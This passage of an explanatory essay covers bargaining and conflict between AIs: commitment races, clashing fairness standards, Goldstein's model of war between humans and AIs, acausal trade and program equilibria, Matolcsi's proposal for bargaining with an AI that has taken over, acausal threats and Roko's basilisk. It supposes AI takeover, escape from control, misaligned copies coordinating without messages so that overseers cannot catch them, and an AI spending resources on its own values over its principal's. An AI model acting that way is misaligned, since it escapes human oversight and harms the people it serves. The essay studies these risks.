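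Bob could read Alice's program before choosing his own. But Alice can foresee that anyone who looks first probably intends to adapt, so she has a reason to add a clause that demands more from those who look. Bob can foresee this clause, so he has to choose between looking, which is safe but gets him a worse deal, and not looking, which risks a fight.

He could instead commit, without first looking at Alice's program, to a program that lowers its demands whenever they clash with hers. This has the same problem, because she can add a clause that demands more from programs that back down.

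His remaining hope is that he and Alice reason so similarly that she will make a fair demand if he does. Copies of one model might reason that similarly. DiGiovanni thinks a shared theory of how to decide is unlikely to be enough for AIs with different origins. They could still differ in how they model the situation, what evidence they find striking and which shortcuts they take.

This leads him to reject game theorists' usual prediction that rational players will end up in a Nash equilibrium. The two AIs that both demanded 60 were not in equilibrium, since either would have done better by demanding 40. Each made the best reply to what it expected the other to demand, but equilibrium requires those expectations to be right. In this kind of bargaining, an AI may prefer not to find out whether they are, because finding out weakens its position.

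DiGiovanni disputes the objection that smart AIs would learn to predict each other from past behaviour. He argues that past dealings probably had lower stakes and that Bob has kept revising his beliefs about others since then, so it is unclear what Alice should extrapolate. Asking what she would do in Bob's place would work if all rational agents thought alike, but he expects them to fall into several clusters, with good predictions only within each cluster. Game theorists can't simply appeal to the evidence either, since people often depart from equilibrium even in simple games.

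This suggests that intelligence and perfect commitment don't guarantee agreement. But the argument doesn't establish how often agreement would fail or give any reason to think failure is likely. An AI demands 60 only if it is fairly confident that the other will yield, and it should soon lose that confidence if others often don't. DiGiovanni expects that smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict overall, because fair demands work with a wider range of partners than greedy ones do, but he thinks people are too sure of this.

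### Whose idea of fairness?

Fair demands are compatible only if both sides mean the same thing by "fair". This is easy in a symmetric game, where a coin toss treats both players alike. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Riché and colleagues, 2021) studies asymmetric games.

In one such game, two AIs can work together in a way that gives them 4 and 1 points or in a way that gives them 2 each, and they get nothing if they choose differently. The first has the larger total, while the second is better for whoever is worse off. A coin toss between the two gives them 3 and 1.5 on average, which maximizes the product of their payoffs, a standard that goes back to the mathematician John Nash. All three answers are impartial, in that they would stay the same if the players swapped places. Impartiality often allows several answers like this, though it does rule some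 out. For example, no impartial standard would pick 1 and 11 points over 15 and 10.

Stastny and colleagues trained learning agents separately, as rival companies might, and then paired them. In games with one obvious way to cooperate, like the Prisoner's Dilemma, agents that had never met typically cooperated. In the asymmetric games, pairs with the same standard of fairness did slightly worse than agents that had trained together, while pairs with different standards did much worse. In one game, where the agents collected coins on a grid, some agents treated a partner's different idea of fairness as cheating and punished it. These failures occurred even though each agent knew the other's exact payoffs, which real bargainers seldom do.

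The researchers then built agents that accept more than one standard. Such an agent first checks whether its partner is just following a different standard. If so, it picks again from its own list of acceptable standards, and it punishes only real defection. This prevented most of the failures, and coordination broke down only between agents whose lists had nothing in common. But if one agent accepts either standard and the other insists on the one it prefers, the stubborn agent gets its way. A company that expects others to build flexible AIs therefore has a reason to build a stubborn one, and two stubborn AIs would again make incompatible demands.

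### AIs that like to fight

So far, we have assumed that conflict only harms the parties. Clifton also considers preferences that make conflict attractive, and the first example shows how they narrow the bargaining range.

Spite, a preference for another agent's loss for its own sake, narrows the range of deals that both sides prefer to war. Suppose that A and B each count a point lost by the other as half a point gained. War is now worth 50 − 15 = 35 to A, because A subtracts half of B's expected 30 points. A peaceful share of 50 would be worth only 50 − 25 = 25. A needs about 57 of the 100 points before it prefers peace, and B needs about 37, so the range shrinks from 20 points to fewer than 7. If each side disliked the other's gains as much as it valued its own, the range would shrink to nothing, because the game would be zero-sum.

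Love of risk on even one side can eliminate every deal that both sides would prefer to war. Suppose A values a share by its square, so that half the prize is worth only a quarter as much to it as the whole. If A has a 60% chance of winning and war still costs it 10 points of value, fighting is worth 60 − 10 = 50 to it. A would need a certain share of about 71 of the 100 points to match that, but B will give up no more than 70. Both sides would still prefer a lottery with the same odds as the war, but only if the loser could be trusted to accept the result. Fearon compared leaders with such tastes to compulsive gamblers and thought there had been few of them, with Hitler as a possible exception. States that gamble their existence tend to disappear, but a new AI has not been through that kind of selection.

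An unforgiving agent would rather punish its counterpart forever than settle for less than it wants. Two unforgiving agents that want different things behave like two AIs that have locked in clashing demands, except that neither chose to lock them in. Clifton considers the pure forms of spite and unforgivingness unlikely. Milder forms still matter because they narrow the range of deals both sides would accept. If that range is 7 points wide, a small misjudgement of the other side's strength is enough to cause a war.

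### War between AI and humanity

Fearon wrote about states. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Simon Goldstein applies Fearon's model to conflict between humans and AIs. The AIs he considers have goals that conflict with people's, can reason strategically, and are collectively about as powerful as humanity. He argues that such a war is fairly likely even though both sides would lose by it.

Some of Goldstein's reasons concern information. Nobody knows how to estimate the chance of winning a war from a benchmark score, and there has never been a war between people and AIs to learn from. AIs are also hard to interpret, and they may behave differently in a war than they did in tests. Goldstein concedes that difficulty in estimating the odds doesn't by itself produce disagreement, since both sides might be equally unsure and put the odds at even. But he adds that people and AIs may analyse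 the same data differently, and that people may be overconfident because they think of AIs as tools that could never fight back.

These additions are plausible, but they are hard to reconcile with his statement that war could happen even if both sides play their best strategies. In Fearon's view, two fully rational sides with the same information should reach the same estimate, so if they disagree because the world is complicated, their rationality is limited. The distinction matters in practice because better forecasting could reduce this kind of disagreement but would not remove the incentive to bluff.

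Goldstein's argument about shifting power is stronger. AIs improve quickly as developers add data and computing power, some of their abilities appear suddenly, and AIs may come to improve themselves. People would be in B's position in the two-year example, facing a rival that can't promise to keep its demands modest as it grows stronger. Sudden jumps are more dangerous than steady growth, because steady growth gives the two sides time to adjust the terms. Some of the things they would bargain over are also sources of power. Accepting an off-switch would weaken AIs in every later negotiation, and letting AIs improve themselves would weaken people in the same way. Goldstein proposes capping the growth of AI capabilities, which would address this cause directly if anyone could enforce the cap.

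Goldstein also worries that a war would have no natural limits. States at war have often spared cities or stopped at a river or a coastline. The economist Thomas Schelling called such obvious limits focal points, and they work best when both sides have something similar to lose. AIs may have no cities or civilians, and their data centres may be inside human cities. Goldstein suggests creating similarities, for instance by giving AIs a territory such as Antarctica or by publishing a list that matches each human city with a computing cluster.

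In his own example, this isn't a commitment problem, though he calls it one. If both sides hold back, each gets 0.4, and a side that escalates alone gets 0.3. Neither gains by breaking the truce, so each only needs to expect the other to hold back. Fearon thought it "farfetched" that two states would fail at that when they could simply talk, and people and AIs could talk too. Focal points probably matter more in deciding *which* line to draw, since one line may favour people and another AIs. Without an obvious candidate, the two sides are more likely to commit to different lines.

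Fearon's theory is about states, and it fits AIs best where no court can enforce a deal, as between rival governments' AIs or between people and AIs that have escaped control. The bargaining range is calculated the same way for AIs as for states. But Fearon treats each side as a single actor that bears the losses from its own wars, and he deliberately sets aside leaders who start wars whose losses fall on their citizens. An intent-aligned AI that works for such a leader inherits the leader's incentives, and it might fight even if there were a deal that the citizens of both countries preferred.

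Neither humanity nor a population of AIs is a single actor. Goldstein points out that AIs could still fight without a government, by waging a guerrilla war. But the lack of a government would also make peace harder, because nobody could sign a treaty on behalf of all the AIs or make them keep it.

The model is also less useful when one side is far stronger, which is why Goldstein limits his argument to AIs of roughly human power. If an AI would win 99 times in 100 and lose only 1 point by fighting, it would reject any deal that gave it less than 98 points, so people could avoid a war and still lose almost everything.

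## How could agents that never interact trade with each other?

Unlike the bargainers in the last section, the parties to an acausal trade cannot talk, inspect each other's code or fight. Each does something the other would want, because it expects the other to be doing the same. Nobody could observe such a trade between distant civilisations, so the case for it consists of philosophical arguments and some mathematics.

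The agents have to care about things they will never see. Many people do. Someone who hates suffering, for example, usually thinks it would be just as bad in another galaxy. An agent that cares only about its own surroundings gains nothing from what happens elsewhere.

### Playing against a copy of yourself

Suppose a machine copies you atom by atom and puts the copy in another room. Each of you can either keep 1 point or give the other 3, and you each care only about your own points. If both give, each gets 3. If both keep, each gets 1. If only one gives, the giver gets nothing and the other gets 4. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and theories of rational choice disagree about what you should do.

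Under causal decision theory (CDT), the right act is the one with the best effects. Nothing you do can affect the other room, and keeping leaves you 1 point better off whatever your copy does. So you keep, your copy does too, and each of you gets 1 point.

Under evidential decision theory (EDT), you choose the act that would be the best news. You therefore give, because if you find yourself giving, your copy is almost certainly giving too and you will get 3, whereas if you keep, you will probably get 1.

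Functional decision theory (FDT), which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed in 2017, gives the same answer for a different reason. Two calculators working out the same sum will show the same number, although neither affects the other. You and your copy are also working through the same problem. Under FDT, you pick the answer that has the best results if everyone working through that problem picks it.

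EDT and FDT can disagree when an act is evidence of something other than a decision. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) discusses an imaginary gene that makes people chew gum and also gives them deadly throat abscesses. Chewing gum protects everyone a little. Among people with the gene, 89% of those who chew die, compared with 99% of those who don't. Among people without it, the figures are 8% and 11%. But most chewers have the gene, so chewing is evidence that you have it too. A simple version of EDT therefore recommends against chewing, while FDT recommends it because your decision doesn't affect whether you have the gene. Defenders of EDT reply that you would already have noticed whether you crave gum, so your choice would tell you nothing more about your genes.

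An agent that follows an updateless decision theory does what it would have wanted to commit to before it learned what it now knows. Suppose a reliable predictor tosses a coin. On heads it gives you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid it $100 on tails. The coin lands tails, and the predictor asks for the $100. Paying gains you nothing now, but before the toss, being someone who pays was worth $4,950 on average, so an updateless agent pays. This matters for acausal trade because an agent may have to keep its side of a bargain after learning that it lives in the world where it gives something up and someone else benefits.

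Few agents are exact copies of each other, so we need to know how much resemblance is enough. Let p be the probability that the other player gives if you give, and q the probability that it gives if you keep. On average, giving gets you 3p and keeping gets you 1 + 3q. Giving is better if p − q is more than one third. More generally, if helping costs you c and the other's help is worth b to you, EDT tells you to help when

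p − q > c/b.

The difference p − q is close to 1 for an exact copy and 0 for a stranger whose choice is unrelated to yours.

Many philosophers think this line of reasoning is a mistake. The usual test is Newcomb's problem, in which you can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open one containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it expected you to take only that box, and nothing if it expected you to take both. In a survey of philosophers that Oesterheld cites, about 30% would take both boxes, as CDT advises, and about 20% only the closed one. Specialists in decision theory were especially likely to take both. People who take one box end up richer, but defenders of CDT answer that the predictor rewards irrational people, and that your choice can't change whether the money is already in the box.

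Even someone who thinks CDT is probably right has some reason to hedge. If the other theories are right, their choice may matter in a huge number of places at once. William MacAskill and other philosophers have argued that even a small chance of this should often decide what they do. But the argument requires comparing the stakes under rival theories, and philosophers have no agreed way to do that.

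### Helping those who think alike

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called cooperation between players who reason alike "superrationality". In one version of his game, 20 people who know that they think alike each answer C or D. Answering C gives $2 to each of the other 19 players, while answering D gives $5 to the player who chose it. Each player gets $38 if everyone answers C, but only $5 if everyone answers D. By the same reasoning as before, C is better if choosing it makes each other player at least 14 percentage points more likely to choose it too, since 14% of $38 is just over $5. The resemblance between players can be weaker than in a two-player game because each choice of C benefits more people.

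Oesterheld argues that agents across a very large universe are playing a game like this. Suppose someone cares only about reducing suffering, and her world has hardly any left. She could reduce it a little further, which is worth 1 unit to her, or fill her world with art and science, which is worth 100 units to agents elsewhere who value them. Somewhere else, an art lover whose world is already full of art could relieve a great deal of suffering while giving up little that he values. If the two reason alike, her choice to make art and science is evidence that he will choose to relieve suffering.

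Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) is meant to work this way. Neither agent has to predict the other in detail or check what the other did. An agent also can't do better by deciding that everyone except itself should cooperate. If Dennis reasons this way, the players who resemble him will too, and they will all defect.

Someone who cooperates because of this argument learns nothing about agents who have never thought of it or who dismiss it. Oesterheld is willing to assume that this rules out 99.99% of all agents. If a billion remain, and your cooperation raises the probability that each of them cooperates by one percentage point, you can expect ten million more cooperators. He points out that you are very likely to gain some cooperators, as long as the agents' choices are mostly independent. Similarly, if one ball in a thousand is blue and you draw a million balls, you can be very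 confident of getting some blue ones.

But large numbers multiply the costs as well. Some of the agents who reason like you also share your values. When you give up something you value to help others, they do the same in their own worlds, and you lose by your own standards each time. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, builds a mathematical model that counts both effects. Suppose there are two sets of values, and each agent can give up c of what it values to create b of what the other kind values. Among the agents whose choices go with yours, what matters is how many have each set of values. With very many agents, helping is worth it if

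b × (share with the other values) > c × (share with your values).

If c is 1 and b is 3, the share with the other values must be more than a quarter. An agent that resembles only near-copies with its own values has nobody to trade with, however many of them there are. Oesterheld doubts that resemblance is so narrow, because agents with almost any goals could use the same method of making decisions.

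The gains can also shrink quickly as the share of agents with other values falls. Suppose agents of two kinds can each divide their resources between both kinds' values, and spending has square-root returns, so that four times the spending does twice as much good. If each kind thinks that half of the relevant agents are of the other kind, the best symmetric deal is for everyone to split their resources evenly, which makes both kinds 41% better off. If each thinks that only a quarter are of the other kind, perhaps because each assumes that it is typical, they each give away 10% of their resources and gain about 5%. If each thinks that only a tenth are, they gain less than 1%. Treutlein finds that the gains hold up better if returns diminish faster than this, because each side then gives up less by sharing.

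The similarity that this kind of trade requires is especially doubtful between people and AIs. A government deciding how to build an AI and an AI deciding how to use a galaxy have different options and knowledge, and they probably think differently. People may take their own choice as weak evidence of what such an AI will do. But the AI may understand people so well that it already knows what they will choose, in which case its own choice gives it no evidence about theirs, and so no reason of this kind to help them. An AI trained on human writing might reason more like people do, though this is a guess.

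### Programs that predict each other

Agents that don't resemble each other might still trade if each can predict the other. Suppose one civilisation cares about animals everywhere and another cares about monuments. The first could build some monuments if and only if it predicts that the second is looking after its own animals, and the second could look after them if and only if it predicts that the first is building monuments. Each prediction then depends on the other, which seems circular.

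Game theorists study a simple version of this problem in which each player submits a computer program. The programs can read each other's code, and then each chooses whether to cooperate or defect. If neither player could do better by submitting a different program, the pair is a program equilibrium. The simplest cooperative program for the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. If both players submit this program, they cooperate, but a single extra space in one copy makes both defect. Players could avoid this by agreeing on the exact text beforehand, but distant civilisations have no way to communicate.

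A program could instead simulate the other program and copy what it does, but two such programs would simulate each other forever. The program in Oesterheld's *Robust program equilibrium* (2018) avoids this by cooperating unconditionally with a small probability e, and otherwise simulating its opponent and copying the result. DiGiovanni and Clifton's disclosure programs also sometimes cooperate unconditionally for this reason.

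Suppose e is 0.05. When two of these programs meet, the first has a 5% chance of cooperating at once. Otherwise it simulates the second, which follows the same rule and may simulate the first, and so on. The chain is 20 levels long on average, counting the original program. The last level cooperates and each level above it copies that move, so both players cooperate.

With the payoffs from the copying example, a program that always defects against Oesterheld's program gets 1 point for defecting and has a 5% chance of 3 more, for an average of 1.15. It would have got 3 by cooperating. Defecting earns more points than cooperating only if e is above two thirds.

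A smaller e gives less away to cheats but makes the chain longer. In the interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), Filan calls the longer chain wasteful, since at e = 0.001 the programs would go through about a thousand levels to reach a predictable result. Oesterheld replies that a clever enough program could recognise the pattern and skip to the answer.

With three players the method can break down. If each program has to simulate two others and e is 0.05, each simulation starts 1.9 new ones on average, so the number of simulations can grow without limit. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, solve this by giving all the programs the same list of random numbers, which determines in advance how deep the simulations go. They prove that the programs can then sustain any achievable outcome that gives each player more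 than it could secure if the others were punishing it. Without a shared list, simulation-based programs can't reach all of these outcomes, and civilisations that have never been in contact would find it hard to share such a list.

The other approach is to prove what a program will do instead of running it. One such program looks for a proof that its opponent will cooperate, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. Two of these programs cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice depends on the other's, because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem. The theorem says that if a formal system can prove "if this statement has a proof, then it is true", it can also prove the statement itself.

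If the statement "both programs cooperate" has a proof, each program will find the proof and cooperate, which makes the statement true. The proof system can prove this conditional because it follows from how the programs work. By Löb's theorem, the system can then prove the statement itself, so both programs find the proof and cooperate.

Andrew Critch, who co-wrote the ARCHES agenda, showed that this still works when the programs search only for proofs up to a certain length, as real programs must. Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell later described a program that cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent will too". This is easy to prove when the opponent is a copy of the program, because both halves of the sentence then describe the same program. Critch thinks distant civilisations would be more likely to reason about each other this way than to run simulations, because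 a short argument can replace endlessly nested simulations.

If one civilisation used simulation and another used proofs, they could still cooperate. In *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, Oesterheld (2022) found that his simulation-based program and three proof-based programs all cooperate with one another, provided e is small enough. A program that cooperates only with an identical opponent doesn't cooperate with any of them. Oesterheld's program is compatible with the proof-based ones because it almost always copies its opponent, so playing against it is much like playing against yourself.

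Most of these programs have the weakness of cooperating even with an opponent that would cooperate no matter what they did. One of the proof-based programs avoids this by also requiring a proof that its opponent would probably defect against a program that always defects. The proofs are also self-fulfilling, for bad outcomes as well as good ones. Oesterheld tells Filan that two programs that each defect if they can prove the other defects will both defect.

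Real AIs are also much harder to analyse than these programs. Cooper and colleagues note that proving things about the output of a large neural network may be impossible, which is one reason they prefer simulation. But simulation requires having the network. A civilisation that no signal can reach would have to guess what other minds exist and then simulate or reason about a typical one.

Program games also leave out the dispute over decision theory. The other program reads the code you submit, so your choice of program affects what it does, and even a follower of CDT would submit a cooperative one. But nothing you do now can affect a distant agent's prediction, so a follower of CDT would not build the monuments when the time came. For the trade to work, an agent must have bound itself beforehand or follow a decision theory that requires it to keep its side anyway.

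### Paying an AI to spare the Earth

The most concrete proposal for acausal trade comes from *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024). People might fail to align a powerful AI in some worlds, where it takes over, and succeed in others. These worlds could be distant parts of a large universe or branches of the "many worlds" that some physicists think quantum mechanics implies. The proposal is that people in the successful worlds offer the AI something in exchange for sparing people in the others.

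The successful civilisation would run many simulations of societies that are about to build powerful AI. When a simulated AI takes over, the simulators watch whether it leaves the people on its simulated Earth alive and free. If it does, they reveal themselves and give it ten real planets. If it doesn't, it gets at most a server to run on. An AI that takes over in the real world can't tell whether it is in one of these simulations, so it has a reason to spare people too.

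Suppose the AI wants as many real planets as possible, and let p be the probability that it is in such a simulation. Sparing people gains it ten planets if it is, and costs it one if it isn't. So it should spare them if

10p > 1 − p,

which is true if p is more than 1 in 11, or about 9%. If people succeed in half of all worlds and run two simulations in each, there are two simulated takeovers for every real one. An AI that knew only this would put p at two thirds.

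The AI has to act early, because once it has spread across many stars, it will probably realise that nobody would bother to simulate so much. Matolcsi's simulators therefore reward an AI only if it rewrites itself so that it will never harm people, and does so before it is clever enough to find out whether it is in a simulation.

Nate Soares, the co-author of FDT, had argued before this that decision theory would not save people from such an AI. He points out that the payment has to come from somewhere. An AI that cares about the total number of planets it gets across all worlds doesn't care how many simulations there are, only how much people pay. If people succeed in a share s of worlds and pay T planets in each, sparing them is worth it to the AI if

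sT > 1 − s.

If s is 20%, then anything over 4 planets is enough. But Soares says that being 20% confident of success is different from expecting success in 20% of worlds, because the outcome may already be nearly certain without people knowing which way it will go. If success would take 75 lucky coin tosses in a row, s is about 1 in 40 billion trillion, and the successful worlds would have to give up more planets than they could ever reach. Matolcsi replies that the relevant worlds include those that diverged from ours 200 years ago, some of which may have handled AI far better. Including those worlds makes s larger, but nobody knows by how much.

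Soares also doubts that the successful worlds would know which AIs to compensate. One AI might want paperclips and another giant gold obelisks. If people knew how common each goal was, they could divide the budget accordingly. For example, if 1% of the AIs that take over want paperclips, people could use 1% of the budget to make paperclips. AIs that want paperclips would then get a hundredth of the compensation, but they would also have to give up a planet in only a hundredth of the cases.

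This works only if people guess the proportions well. Soares expects them to spread their offers over an enormous number of imaginable AIs that never arise. If the AI that really took over got only a millionth of its proper share, people would have to offer a million times as much. Matolcsi answers that a young AI would know even less than a mature civilisation about which AIs really arise, so it could not conclude from its own peculiarities that it was real. Soares thinks it could, because the simplest explanation of what it sees is that it lives in an ordinary physical world. They did not agree, and Matolcsi offered to bet $100 on what a panel of judges would say.

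People who succeed may also decide not to keep their side of the trade. They would already be safe, and giving up ten planets to save one is a bad deal for anyone who just wants as many good lives as possible. Matolcsi thinks a few people who feel strongly about it could provide the planets, and he intends to be one of them. Commenters on his post objected that nobody today can guarantee what they will want after such a change. He compared his promise to a child's vow to spend a hundred-millionth of his adult fortune on action figures, which an adult might well keep.

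Other simulators could compete with the offer. One commenter pointed out that an AI that had taken over could run its own simulations to reassure its earlier self that it was safe to ignore the human ones. If people are unlikely to win, the AI would have far more resources for simulations across all worlds than they would. The commenter concluded that the share of resources people can get through the trade is roughly proportional to their chance of winning.

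Ten planets may also be too little, because the AI might want to turn the whole Earth into its first factory, and sparing people would then delay its expansion. Matolcsi cites an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that each year of delay puts one five-billionth of the reachable universe permanently out of reach. That is far more than ten planets, though still a tiny part of what a successful civilisation would own.

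The argument is strongest for an AI that takes simulations seriously and loses little by sparing people. It would not protect people from an AI that ignores such arguments, or from one that kills billions in the rush to take over, as Matolcsi acknowledges. It makes it somewhat less certain that an AI takeover would kill everyone, but it is a poor reason to take more risks with AI.

### Which deal?

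Even agents that are willing to trade acausally have to settle on the same deal without talking. In an example from Oesterheld, three players who reason alike can send each other pieces of cake but can't communicate. Player 1 has one strawberry cake and one vanilla cake, and likes vanilla twice as much as strawberry. Player 2 has three vanilla cakes but likes strawberry four times as much as vanilla. Player 3 has one strawberry cake and likes both kinds equally.

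In one deal, player 1 gets one strawberry cake and two vanilla, player 2 gets one strawberry, and player 3 gets two vanilla. In another, player 2 gets both strawberry cakes and the others get two vanilla cakes each. The table shows what each player's cakes are worth to them, with a cake of the kind they like less worth 1 point.

| | No trade | First deal | Second deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
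| Player 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 |
| Player 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Everyone gains from either deal, but player 1 prefers the first and player 2 the second. Adding up the points can't settle which deal is better, because each player's points measure only that player's own preferences, and there is no basis for treating one player's point as equal to another's. The second deal has the higher total, 14 to 11, but if we wrote player 1's points in units a tenth the size, the first deal would have the higher total, 56 to 50.

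Oesterheld wants all cooperators to pursue one compromise goal, a weighted sum of everyone's goals. Treutlein proves that if the cooperators use different weights, some other outcome would have been better for everyone. He also shows that common ways of putting everyone's goals on the same scale can leave some agents worse off than if they had never cooperated. He prefers the Nash bargaining solution, which multiplies the players' gains instead of adding them. The first deal scores 2 × 1 × 1 = 2 and the second scores 1 × 5 × 1 = 5, so the second wins whatever units we use. Treutlein suggests that distant agents might all settle on this solution because it follows from a few plausible principles.

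But gains have to be measured from a starting point. With the cakes, that is what each player already has. Between distant civilisations, it is what each would do without a deal, which is unclear because there are no negotiations that could fail. Each might pursue its own values, or it might pick the fallback that would most improve its bargaining position, as someone making a threat does. Treutlein shows that this second choice can leave an agent worse off than if nobody had cooperated. A subgroup may also do better by making a separate deal without the others.

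These are the same bargaining problems as in the last section, except that the agents can't talk. But disagreement should do less damage here than between AIs that can fight. As long as neither punishes unfairness, two distant civilisations with different ideas of a fair compromise only lose some of the possible gains.

### What it would mean for an AI's design

If ECL is sound, an AI's partners are agents that reason as it does, want different things, and care about what happens in its part of the universe. The AI also needs some idea of what they want. Partners don't have to be able to repay each other directly. Alice may be able to help only Bob, Bob only Carol, and Carol only Alice. If all three reason alike, each should help, although nobody repays the one who helped them.

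Nobody knows what such agents value. Oesterheld suggests starting with things that many different agents would probably welcome, such as cooperation on Earth, openness to several moral views, and further thought about morality. People would want most of these anyway. They can leave the harder questions until someone, possibly an AI, is better able to answer them.

This only works if the AI is willing to consider the questions. An AI that follows CDT and expects to be copied tomorrow has a reason to commit today to cooperating with its copies, because it can still affect what they will do. It might even rewrite itself to cooperate with all its future copies. But it has no reason of this kind to cooperate with agents that already exist elsewhere, since it can't affect them. So an AI that starts with CDT might never take part in ECL, however intelligent it becomes. Oesterheld therefore thinks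 that making sure future AIs reason correctly about decision theory is one of the most important practical steps.

That doesn't mean developers should build EDT or an updateless theory into AIs now. Experts disagree about which theory is right, and an AI that could not revise a mistaken one might be worse than an AI that follows CDT. Treutlein warns that promoting ECL could increase other risks from advanced AI. For example, it would be harder to catch misaligned copies of an AI plotting together if they cooperated without exchanging messages. It seems safer to keep an AI's views on decision theory open to correction, and to make sure it doesn't make binding commitments before it understands the subject. Little work is under way on any of this. ECL is not currently a priority even at the Center on Long-Term Risk, where some of the work began, according to the center's *Overview* of the research.

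Critch argues that it is more efficient for an AI to work out which norms a whole society of distant civilisations would agree on than to bargain with them one by one. He calls the result "acausal normalcy" because he expects many of these norms to be familiar. His main example is respect for boundaries, such as asking before you enter someone's home or, on a larger scale, their planet. He thinks moral philosophers have long been doing roughly this kind of reasoning. But he doesn't expect AIs to discover these norms and obey them automatically, and he doesn't offer them as a solution to AI safety.

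The philosopher Nick Bostrom has a similar idea that puts more emphasis on power. He suggests there may be a "cosmic host", one or more very powerful beings whose preferences or agreements shape what happens on the largest scale. They might be advanced aliens, superintelligent AIs, or whoever runs the simulation if we live in one. Bostrom thinks people have moral and prudential reasons to build AI that would be a good citizen among such beings, and that insisting human norms must always win would be arrogant.

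Neither idea gives engineers much practical guidance. Nobody has observed the cosmic host, and people who try to guess its norms are likely to project their own onto it. Critch's example of boundaries is more useful, because respecting them would make an AI a better neighbour on Earth even if there were nobody beyond it.

An AI's principal may still ask why the AI is using resources to benefit distant agents. If the principal cares about what happens in distant places, ECL can serve the principal's own values. If the principal cares only about Earth, most distant agents have nothing to offer, and an AI that gave resources away to them would be acting on its own values instead of the principal's. A principal might also worry that an AI guided by its predictions of distant agents could respond to their threats as well as their offers.

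## Could an AI be threatened by an agent it never interacts with?

In the last section, one civilisation cared about animals everywhere, another cared about monuments, and each served the other's values because it predicted that the other was doing the same. The monument builders could instead breed animals and torment them unless they predict that the animal lovers are building monuments. If the animal lovers work this out and build monuments to prevent it, the threat has succeeded even though the two civilisations never communicated.

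This is an acausal threat. The animal lovers gain from the trade, but the threat leaves them worse off than if the monument builders had never thought of them.

The monument builders' threat works only if several conditions hold. The animal lovers have to think about the builders in enough detail to know that they exist, what they want, and what they will do if they don't get it. The builders have to predict how the animal lovers will respond. They also have to base their treatment of the animals on that prediction, because giving in achieves nothing if they would torment the animals anyway. Finally, they must carry out the punishment when they predict a refusal.

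A follower of causal decision theory (CDT) would not do that, or even bind itself to do it, because nothing it does can affect the animal lovers. An updateless agent, which does what it would have wanted to commit to before it learned the facts, might go through with it. But any threatener would prefer to be feared without having to punish anyone, so the threat works only if the target knows the threatener well enough to rule out a bluff.

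### When threats pay

Suppose the threatener gains 10 if the target yields and loses 1 if it has to punish a refusal. Let y be the probability that the target yields. Making the threat is worth it on average if

10y − (1 − y) > 0,

which is true when y is more than 1 in 11, or about 9%. If yielding is worth b to the threatener and punishing costs c, the threshold is c/(b + c). It falls as the prize grows. When the target controls enough to make yielding worth 1,000, a threat pays even if the chance of success is only 1 in 1,000.

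An AI that refuses every threat can still be threatened if the threatener doesn't know that it refuses. Suppose the threatener can't tell one AI from another and knows only how common refusal is. A threat loses it one point if the AI refuses and gains it 10 points if the AI gives in. If 95% of AIs refuse, a threat loses 0.45 points on average, so the threatener leaves them all alone. If 90% refuse, a threat gains 0.1 points on average. The threatener then threatens every AI, and the nine in ten that refuse are punished because the others give in often enough to make threats worthwhile.

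Better prediction helps AIs that refuse to yield to threats. Suppose half of all AIs yield, and the threatener can tell which ones with 95% accuracy. Only 5% of the AIs it predicts will refuse would actually yield, so it doesn't threaten that group. At 80% accuracy, 20% of them would yield, so it threatens everybody.

An AI also has to refuse the worst threats. If it gives in once the threatened harm passes some limit, threateners have a reason to go past that limit. And no policy deters an agent that ignores it, such as one that committed to its threat without predicting how the AI would respond, or one that enjoys carrying out the punishment.

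### Roko's basilisk

The best-known acausal threat is a thought experiment that a user called Roko posted to the forum LessWrong in 2010. Roko argued that a future AI, even one built to serve human values, might punish people who had known it could exist but had not given all their spare income to help bring it about. Fear of this punishment would make people work harder, so the AI would arrive sooner. The argument is known as Roko's basilisk, after a mythical reptile that kills with a glance, because it supposedly endangers anyone who hears it.

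Other users broadly rejected the argument, according to LessWrong's *Roko's basilisk*. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the forum, deleted the post and banned the topic for several years. The ban made the basilisk famous and convinced many outsiders that the forum's users believed in it.

The simplest objection is that once the AI exists, punishing people uses up resources and can't change when they built it. Some decision theories allow an agent to follow through anyway, but an agent that uses one can also adopt a policy of refusing blackmail. For the threat to work, the target also needs to know a great deal about the threatener. Yudkowsky wrote in 2014 that nobody on Earth, himself included, knew enough to set themselves up for this kind of blackmail even if they tried. People can't inspect the code of an AI that nobody has written, so they can't tell an AI that would punish them from one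 that would let them worry but never punish them. Yudkowsky added that an AI that tortured people for this would not be serving human values.

These are good reasons for people not to worry, but they are weaker for an advanced AI, which might be able to model other advanced AIs in detail. Yudkowsky accepted that two AIs that knew each other well enough might overcome the problem of bluffing, though he had in mind AIs that were trying to cooperate.

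### The Oracle and its simulators

A distant agent might also influence an AI by changing what it believes. In *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024), David Matolcsi imagines that people have built an Oracle, an AI that honestly predicts what they will observe after each decision they might make. A neighbouring alien civilisation demands territory. The people ask the Oracle how likely their President is to approve of the outcome ten years later if they fight, and if they give in.

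By any normal calculation, they should fight. But the Oracle reasons that a short simulation of an Oracle at a turning point in history takes little compute, so there may be far more simulated Oracles than real ones. One reason to run such simulations would be to influence real Oracles, which can't tell that they are real. The Oracle also estimates that the aliens' values are more common among civilisations than human values are, so the simulators probably favour the aliens. They would therefore show a simulated Oracle a President who approves after a surrender and is angry after a war.

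Suppose that 999 out of 1,000 Oracles in this position are simulated. The real President would approve of a war with 90% probability and of a surrender with 20%, while the simulated one always approves of surrender and never of war. The Oracle then estimates the chance of approval at 99.9% for surrender and 0.09% for war, so people hand over the territory.

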